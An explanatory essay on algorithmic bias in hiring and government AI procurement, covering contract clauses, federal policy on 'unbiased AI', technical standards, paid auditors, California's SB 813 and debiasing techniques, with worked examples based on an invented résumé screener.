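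Standard contracts could spare officials some of this work. The European Commission has supported the drafting of model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses grew out of contract terms developed by the city of Amsterdam. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a lighter version for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary, and the buyer still needs an ordinary contract for matters such as price and liability.

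The clauses put the technical details in annexes, where the buyer and supplier are supposed to describe the data, the required accuracy and the oversight arrangements. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, objects that the model clauses leave these annexes nearly empty. For the screener, someone would have to specify which groups to compare, what ratio is acceptable, whose applications to test and how often. A city that can't interpret an R-squared will be tempted to let the vendor write the annexes, and the vendor would then set the standard for its own product.

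No single figure could suit résumé screeners, traffic cameras and chatbots alike, but the drafters could publish completed sample annexes for the products that public bodies buy most often. A small town could then copy the annex for hiring tools and change the numbers if it had reason to.

### Who can refuse a purchase?

Some cities do reject products over concerns about AI. One city's policy required every AI purchase to pass a review. Its IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Another city stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because the city was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

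In Rebecca's city, the employee who reviewed AI purchases could veto them. In other cities, reviewers had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. A city's total budget matters little here. A department that wants new software is under pressure from a deadline and a backlog, and a reviewer without a veto can only raise concerns about people who may never find out why they were rejected. The veto solved this problem in Rebecca's city, and other cities could adopt it without hiring anyone, though a reviewer who can't interpret the evidence might approve or block too much.

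Cities also find it hard to leave a vendor because they usually have to sign a contract before they can try the software, which many vendors keep behind a paywall. Once the software began to cause harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. A short paid trial that ends with an acceptance test would let a city find a ratio of 0.6 before committing for years.

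Cities often had to do the monitoring themselves as well. One city bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on doing them, so employees devised their own measures. Some officials welcomed such work because it stopped vendors from choosing which results to report, but seven of the 19 thought vendors should be responsible for it.

### When the buyer means something else by bias

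A government can use its purchases to promote its preferred definition of bias. Under President Biden, White House guidance required federal agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination in AI that affected people's rights. The Trump administration revoked that guidance. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which uses federal purchasing against what the administration regards as ideological bias.

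The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-26-04 to explain how to apply the order. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out two principles for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

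The government argues that agencies need reliable outputs, free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's founders, when people asked for pictures of them. An official who uses an LLM to summarise evidence has good reason to want accuracy, whatever her politics.

The order's list of the forms that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" takes in AI is more contentious. It includes discrimination by race or sex, which civil rights lawyers would also call bias, but also the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Someone who attributes the screener's ratio of 0.6 to recruiters' unconscious bias is relying on a concept that the order lists as part of the problem.

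Under M-26-04, an agency that wants to buy an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

- the policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, such as a model card;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use of the model requires it, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters on the model's outputs, and the methods and results of any bias evaluations. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the regulations of any non-federal government. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

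Agencies should make compliance with the principles a material condition of eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if a vendor violates the principles and refuses to correct the problem. American cities rarely had such a clear remedy when a vendor withheld figures on group disparities.

### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, has written its own clause for AI purchases. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from the agency's normal purchasing rules, and formal rulemaking is to follow. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. Much of the clause is about protecting that data.

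GSA weakened the language on neutrality after two rounds of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users want facts. They must still provide documents and testing methods about the "unbiased AI principles" if the agency asks. They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

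The government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

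Contractors' objections to that draft resembled the excuses in the FactSheet study. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued that platform providers like Palantir can't generally guarantee a model's neutrality. The chipmaker Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA partly agreed, and passed duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

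Reactions to the final text were warmer. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" at the removal of most references to the principles. Tillipman considers the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expects the shorter version to do much less harm, but thinks an official with a political agenda could still pressure a vendor.

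Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test models for bias, but she worries that people could interpret the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in very different ways. An agency might use it to reject a vendor whose model gives answers it dislikes. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

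### Political neutrality and group disparities

Vought suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias evaluation. A tester could ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, and compare how readily it complies and how many caveats it adds. The method is the same as for matched résumés, but it detects unequal treatment of opinions rather than people.

| Test | What the tester compares | What it can miss |
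|---|---|---|
| Political prompt pairs | Answers to requests from opposing political positions | Unequal treatment of job applicants |
| Matched résumés | Decisions about applicants who differ only in name | Postcodes and hobbies that stand in for group membership |
| Impact ratio | Selection rates of real applicants from each group | Whether a good reason explains the gap |

An LLM could discuss taxes even-handedly and still have an impact ratio of 0.6 when it screens résumés. GSA's clause gives agencies a broad right to test for "bias", so an agency could choose to measure that ratio. But neither of the principles in M-26-04 requires selection rates to be equal, or even to be calculated.

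The memorandum's requirements apply to every LLM an agency buys, apart from exceptions such as national security systems, but agencies decide whether to extend them to other models. If the invented screener is a simpler model that scores résumés and generates no text, the requirements would probably not cover it, although it could do group B just as much harm.

A developer that sells an LLM-based screener to both a city and a federal agency might adjust the model so that more people from group B advance and the screener meets the city's minimum ratio of 0.8. The memorandum doesn't settle whether such an adjustment is an ideological judgment. If it was made to comply with a local law, the federal agency could ask the developer to disclose it. A cautious developer might therefore drop the adjustment or keep it only in the city's version. Either way, applicants elsewhere would not benefit from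 the city's requirement.

M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A later administration could keep the same disclosure requirements and threat of contract termination but use them to demand selection rates by race and sex.

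## Technical standards and certification

A city official who can't judge a vendor's bias figures may ask for a certificate instead. How much this helps applicants from group B depends on what the certificate covers.

A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. A certificate is a written statement, usually from an outside firm, that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. An auditor is accredited if a separate accreditation body has checked its competence and impartiality. The résumé screener's developer could follow a standard without seeking a certificate, and it could also buy a certificate from a consultant with no accreditation.

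### How a voluntary document becomes hard to avoid

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard until somebody it depends on starts to use it. Suppose a large employer asks every vendor of hiring software for a certificate. One vendor gets certified to keep that customer, then advertises the certificate to others. Its rivals get certified too so they don't look worse, and an insurer adds a question about certification to its application form. Even with no change in the law, a vendor without a certificate may struggle to get shortlisted after a few years.

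Negligence law can add to the pressure to follow a standard, because American courts often consider whether the defendant followed its industry's usual practice, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that practice. Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute, as the EU did when it gave some legal protection to developers that follow certain European standards. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed either ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, or the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state has since replaced that act with a narrower one.

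Lawyers may treat a standard as compulsory even sooner. The engineers' association IEEE published a standard on algorithmic bias in January 2025. Two weeks later the law firm DLA Piper (2025) was offering to help clients "meet these new requirements", though the standard was voluntary. NIST tried to prevent this kind of reading of its own guidance. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), the agency's Special Publication (SP) 1270, states that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence.

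### What five documents require on bias

A standard can prescribe a process, a measurement or an outcome. For the screener, a process rule might require the developer to review the training data, a measurement rule might require it to calculate both groups' selection rates, and an outcome rule might forbid release if the impact ratio is below 0.8.

IEEE 7003-2024 is mostly about process. IEEE (2025) lists it as active and free to read. It contains criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, guidelines on stating the uses for which the developer designed and validated the algorithm, and suggestions for preventing users from misreading the results. The working group's IEEE page describes a "Bias Profile" as the standard's centrepiece. The group wants developers to make the most of "productive bias", which guides a model's predictions, and to reduce harmful bias. According to StandICT.eu's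 *IEEE* entry, the draft had the bolder aim of helping users certify how they had worked to eliminate negative bias.

Schwartz and colleagues describe a case where stating the intended uses mattered. Several American cities had an algorithm for the early screening of homeless people who needed housing. Some used it as a full assessment instead, and its developers began to withdraw it. An employer that turned the screener's score into an automatic cut-off would make the same mistake.

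*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, has the most to offer on measurement. It was published by ISO and IEC, international bodies whose members are national standards organisations. As a technical report (TR), it informs readers but sets no requirements, so a developer can neither meet it nor fail it. One chapter covers several fairness measures, and a hiring screener could do well on one and badly on another. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A could do the job, and 240 of 1,000 from group B. The screener advances 280 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants from group A, and 168 qualified and 12 unqualified applicants from group B. It has then advanced 70% of the qualified applicants in each group, but 30% of all applicants from group A and only 18% from group B.

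| Measure in TR 24027 | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who advance | 30% | 18% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants who advance | 70% | 70% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants who advance | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that its product satisfies equality of opportunity, a measure in an international report, while the impact ratio stayed at 0.6. Whether the claim was true would also depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the recruiters decided, their preferences would affect the measure as well as the model.

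TR 24027 remains current, and ISO/IEC (2024) added a companion, TS 12791, which covers ways to treat unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict a number.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard that vendors are most likely to cite in sales presentations, because firms sell certificates for it. It prescribes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its AI. In 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that issue those certificates.

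Schwartz and colleagues wrote NIST's SP 1270 as guidance, and NIST's *AI Research* (2020) page still presents it as a first step. They sort bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds, and criticize most remedies for dealing only with the last. They survey fairness measures without choosing one, because the right choice depends on the use, and mention the four-fifths rule only in a footnote.

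Standards writers could not have copied a single test from American law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether someone alleging disparate impact must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice, as well as unlikely to be due to chance. Disability law raises another difficulty, because a screener can give disabled and non-disabled applicants equal average scores, and even have a perfect impact ratio, yet still reject one person because of a disability.

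According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the framework is voluntary and was released in January 2023. Its instructions fall under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organisation's policies and practices for managing AI risks should be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively", wording that Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025) reproduces. Under "measure", the framework gives a general instruction to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

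NIST is now revising the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 passage on prioritising diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks will presumably be removed. The instruction to evaluate fairness and bias doesn't use those words, so it could remain. The framework is still available, and NIST's main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed it after an update in September 2026.

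| Document | What it mainly prescribes on bias | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Process | Active |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nothing binding; explains measurements | Current |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Current; firms certify against it |
| NIST SP 1270 | Nothing binding; explains sources of bias and offers guidance | Available; a "first step" |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Process, plus measurement of the organisation's choosing | Available; under revision |

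None of the five sets a minimum impact ratio or any other outcome that a hiring tool must reach.

### Certifying the developer of a biased screener

Suppose the screener's developer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first decides which products and activities its management system will cover, and includes the screener. It adopts an AI policy, names the people responsible and sets criteria for the risks it will accept. One criterion might be that a senior manager must approve any release with an impact ratio below 0.8.

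The developer then assesses the risks and, in a separate exercise, the screener's possible effects on individuals and groups. Here a careful team would calculate the 0.6, although the standard doesn't name that measure. Next, the developer compares its safeguards with a list in the standard's annex, which covers areas such as data quality and origin, testing, and information for users. It must justify leaving out any safeguard on the list. It must also monitor the system, audit itself and correct failures.

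Finally, an outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. If she finds no serious gap, her firm issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with yearly checks.

The developer could pass the audit with a ratio of 0.6. The senior manager might read the figure, write that customers value the screener's accuracy, and approve the release. The auditor could question the reasoning, but the developer would have followed its own procedure. It would be more likely to fail if its policy banned releases below 0.8 and it shipped the screener anyway. A developer that promises less is therefore less likely to fail an audit, which is a poor incentive. The certificate also describes how the developer manages its AI, so an employer that treats it as an assessment of the screener has misread it.

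Still, the process would leave a dated record of the ratio and the name of the person who accepted it. A city could ask for that record before buying. A rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for it too, which gives the developer a reason to keep its tests out of the ordinary files. Alongside its advice on the IEEE standard, DLA Piper advertises "privileged" bias testing, which is arranged through lawyers so that the results may stay confidential in a lawsuit.

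### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

A detailed standard on bias would have to settle questions of value, such as how large a gap between groups to tolerate. Critics object that the members of standards committees are not accountable to voters, and that too many of them work for companies with an interest in the result. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large vendor can more easily afford to send staff to them than a charity that represents rejected applicants can.

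In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 55% of the members of the committee drafting Europe's AI standards came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a count of seats doesn't measure influence, but the imbalance is large. AI Standards Hub's entry *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) lists a draft European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283.

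Committees' choices also spread to countries whose citizens had little part in making them. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) is a national edition of TR 24027. India plans to adopt the report unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) invited public comments on the plan. But the document left out the technical content because it was identical to the original's, which ISO and IEC sell. Anyone who wanted to comment on the substance had to find the original or contact the bureau.

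Defenders of standards bodies reply that legislators lack the time and expertise to write test procedures. A statute is unlikely to specify how many applicants a reliable test needs, or how to estimate the results when nobody recorded applicants' race. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that European law's ban on indirect discrimination, the European term for disparate impact, gives no clear-cut rule, because whether a gap is justified depends on all the circumstances of the case. Some standards bodies also consult widely. According to NIST, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to its framework over 18 months.

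The reply is convincing about arithmetic but much less so about thresholds. Engineers are well placed to say how to calculate a selection rate, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether 0.8 is fair enough. The five documents mostly avoid the objection by setting no threshold, but that leaves the decision to the developer, who is less accountable to group B than any committee would be.

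A standard written only for hiring tools would divide the work better, because it could specify the test in detail and leave the minimum ratio to legislators or buyers. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues for legal rules specific to each sector, and much of his reasoning also applies to standards, since a gap that is harmless in film recommendations may be serious in hiring. The standards committee would still influence the result through its choice of measure, so it would need members who represent applicants.

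Critics who want more democratic control should also expect to dislike some of its results. For example, an elected president's administration ordered the removal of diversity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who assess them, so the terms of an audit matter. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson and colleagues, describes their audit of pymetrics, a hiring company that scored applicants on how they played short games. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University about $100,000 for the audit. The auditors examined the source code and were free to publish whatever they found. They confirmed that the company checked its models against the four-fifths rule before using them, but they did not test whether the games measured anything a job required.

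HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to conduct an audit, and in January 2021 publicised it as a good result on fairness. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered only one narrow use of the software. The audit did not cover the facial analysis that critics had attacked and that HireVue was dropping. The auditors may have done everything HireVue asked, but a reader of the announcement could still have believed that the audit had cleared the whole product.

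Better evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

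In Gujarat, auditors under the usual arrangement often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. But AI auditors who depend on their clients for the next contract face much the same temptation to report favorable results.

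An auditor can depend on a company for model access as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that state senator Jerry McNerney's office republished, describes an investigation of a security incident at OpenAI by the evaluation group METR. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. An outside auditor of a hiring tool built on a large language model could also face model access costs, though smaller ones.

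### California's SB 813

In September 2026, California enacted Senate Bill (SB) 813, a law on private AI verifiers that takes effect in January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for assessing safety risks.

The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page does not mention bias or discrimination. It requires a state agency to write, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No developer or employer has to hire one. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a commission to set minimum standards for whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, according to a California State Assembly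 analysis.

One way the final law could still affect bias is through "covered" audits, which it defines as those that assess the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. California law forbids discrimination in employment, so an audit of the screener's safeguards against it would seem to qualify. However, a verifier can be designated without offering audits of legal compliance.

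The other route is through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording isn't limited to safety, so an employer sued over the screener could point to such an audit, and the applicant could answer with the ratio of 0.6. How much the audit helped would depend on which standard the auditor used. If the standard covered only process, like ISO/IEC 42001, the audit would provide little evidence of whether the employer had treated group B fairly.

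The law addresses part of the independence problem that Duflo and colleagues found. A company may pay its verifier the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the verifier's conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest. But the company still chooses its verifier, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and transparency.

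The agency has not yet identified any standards under SB 813, so it could include one on hiring discrimination. It must convene working groups to advise it on which standards to choose. The law guarantees places in these groups for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts, but not for civil rights specialists or anyone who represents job applicants. The agency may invite such people and consult labour and civil society organisations.

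## Reducing bias inside the model

An uneasy engineer, a hostile audit or a city's purchasing rules can lead the résumé screener's developer to seek a higher impact ratio. The developer then has to debias the model, which means changing its data, training or outputs to reduce a measured disparity between groups. Before training, engineers can alter the examples the model learns from. During training, they can change what the learning procedure rewards. After training, they can change how the model's scores become decisions.

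Deleting the column that records people's group is the obvious first attempt, but it often fails. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on several datasets with and without that column. On US census records, the share of men predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without the column for sex, the gap was 16.7 points. Another column recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife, so the model could still infer most people's sex. On Dutch census records, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 points to 17.9. The invented screener has a ratio of 0.6 even though it has never had a column for group.

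### Reweighing the recruiters' decisions

Suppose the screener's training data cover 1,000 past applicants from each group, and the recruiters advanced 300 from group A and 180 from group B. Reweighing, one of the methods that Kamiran and Calders describe, leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more than others. The weight compares how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated with how common it is in the data:

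weight = (group's share of applicants × outcome's share of applicants) ÷ share of applicants with both

Half of the 2,000 applicants come from group A, and the recruiters advanced 480 of the 2,000, or 24%. If group and outcome were unrelated, advanced applicants from group A would make up 0.5 × 0.24 = 12% of the data. They actually make up 15%, so each gets a weight of 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.80.

| Past decision | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
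|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, advanced | 300 | 12% | 15% | 0.80 | 240 |
| Group B, advanced | 180 | 12% | 9% | 1.33 | 240 |
| Group A, rejected | 700 | 38% | 35% | 1.09 | 760 |
| Group B, rejected | 820 | 38% | 41% | 0.93 | 760 |

After weighting, the share of applicants whom recruiters advanced is 24% in each group. During training, an error on a successful applicant from group B counts 1.33 times as much as it would without weighting, so training adjusts the model more strongly to avoid it. The developer needs each past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but the finished screener can assess applicants without that information.

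The same paper describes two blunter methods. The developer could relabel 60 rejected applicants from group B as successes and 60 successful applicants from group A as rejections, picking the most borderline cases, which would also leave 240 successes in each group. The developer could instead duplicate some borderline records and drop others. With a decision tree, duplicating and dropping records cut the gap in the US census data from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

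Reweighing data to balance it doesn't guarantee equal predictions, and it can hurt people. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated thousands of datasets in which a model had to identify people with some condition, as a hospital might. In one set of simulations, 13.5% of a minority group had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing narrowed the difference between the groups' miss rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's true cases, 36.8% instead of 30.7%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

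Reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate. The larger group dominates that rate, so the smaller group's predictions have further to move. Here the smaller group had the higher rate, so lowering its predictions meant losing correct diagnoses.

For the résumé screener, reweighing would help group B and somewhat disadvantage group A, and whether that is fair depends on why the recruiters' rates differed. Ionescu and colleagues gave their simulated patients accurate diagnoses, but they accept that reweighing may correct an error where the labels are biased, which is plausible for recruiters who favoured group A. However, the weights in the table correct for the whole gap between 30% and 18% as if it were all prejudice. If part of it came from differences in experience, the weights overcorrect, and the calculation can't show this. The simulated models could also see each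 person's group, so the results may not fully apply to a screener that can't.

### Penalties and separate cut-offs

An engineer can intervene during training by changing the loss function, the score that training minimizes. Normally it counts errors, but the engineer can add a penalty for the gap between groups. Suppose one version of the screener is wrong about 20% of applicants and has a gap of 12 percentage points, while another is wrong about 21% and has a gap of 4. If each point of gap adds as much to the loss as a tenth of a point of error, the first version has the lower loss, 21.2 against 21.4. If it adds as much as a quarter of a point, the second does, 22 against 23. Someone has to choose that weight, and the reason for the choice has to come from outside the loss function.

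After training, the developer can give each group its own cut-off score without changing the model. Lowering group B's cut-off until 240 of its applicants advance would bring the screener's ratio to 0.8. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) calculated what several such rules would cost a lender, using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and records of who later defaulted. They assumed a loan was worth making if at least 82% of people in the applicant's group with the same score would avoid default.

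| Rule | What must be equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | The score required | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Share of non-defaulters who qualify, and share of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who qualify | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to qualify than white people who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity over demographic parity partly because of the incentives it creates. When a score predicts badly for a small group, a lender with a single cut-off can turn most of that group away. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers from every group, so it bears the cost of not being able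 to identify them and can reduce that cost by collecting better information. Hardt and colleagues also advise developers to use separate cut-offs only when they can no longer improve the data or inputs.

Equalized odds is a strict rule because it holds every group to the accuracy of the group the score predicts worst. It also usually requires some random selection. People who score above an upper cut-off always qualify, and people who score between the upper and lower cut-offs qualify with some probability. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that a member of one group may then have no way to get the odds of approval that the rule gives to members of another. Two people with the same score can have different chances of approval even though their groups' averages match.

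### Why the fairness measures conflict

The credit rules equalise different things, and a developer might hope to satisfy them all with a good enough model. Simple arithmetic usually prevents it. For the screener, four quantities matter in each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of applicants who could do the job.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the screener rejects.
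- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it advances.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties the four together. Take a group of *N* applicants. There are *pN* qualified people, and the screener advances *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people, and it advances (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of them. Precision fixes the ratio of unqualified to qualified people on the shortlist at (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a precision of 0.8, for instance, there is one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. So:

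(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the developer achieves a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The false positive rate must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B.

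| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and advanced | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified applicant from group B. The developer could set both false positive rates to 10% and keep the false negative rates at 20%, but then precision would be 89% in group A and 67% in group B, and recruiters might learn to distrust group B's shortlist. The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates disappears only if the base rates are equal or the shortlist contains no mistakes. The dispute over COMPAS arose from the same conflict, since 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in Chouldechova's data reoffended.

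Software can calculate all of these rates, but people have to decide which ones should match between groups. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the false negative rate and an employer about precision, while an American court would start with selection rates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The base rate can also be disputed, because if biased recruiters decided who counted as qualified, group B's true rate could be well above 0.2.

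Even a model that satisfies the chosen measure may be unfair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two hypothetical scores. One is adjusted up or down according to a stand-in for each person's group, such as the language they speak at home. The other depends only on wealth, which happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object to the first and accept the second, yet Hardt and colleagues give both exactly the same statistical relationship to group membership and repayment. No test based only on groups, scores and outcomes can distinguish them, so Hardt and colleagues present their measures as a way to find problems that need investigating.

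### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Two models can be equally accurate and still produce different disparities, because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, while disparity depends partly on who suffers them. Developers who defend a disparity as necessary for accuracy, as some do, may therefore be wrong. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 from group B could do the job, and that the developer trains two versions of the screener.

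| Applicants advanced | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 280 | 234 |
| Group A, unqualified | 20 | 6 |
| Group B, qualified | 168 | 214 |
| Group B, unqualified | 12 | 26 |
| Total advanced | 480 | 480 |
| Total qualified among them | 448 | 448 |
| Impact ratio | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The employer gets 448 good candidates on a shortlist of 480 either way. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because many different rules can fit the same data about equally well, and small choices, such as which records the developer samples or which random number starts the training, determine which rule comes out. (Version 2 isn't beyond criticism. It advances 89% of the qualified applicants in group B and 59% of those in group A, so it violates equal opportunity, which version 1 satisfies.)

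Multiplicity matters in court because an applicant can win a disparate impact case by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer equally well. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) propose a definition that requires an alternative people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

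They say "project" because past results are too easy to game. An applicant's lawyer could propose a rule that selects exactly the people who succeeded in the developer's old data, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless. Developers normally guard against this by testing models on data they held back, but by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the data. A court would therefore have to judge whether the alternative is likely to work on new applicants. Simpler models generally deserve more trust on this point than complicated ones.

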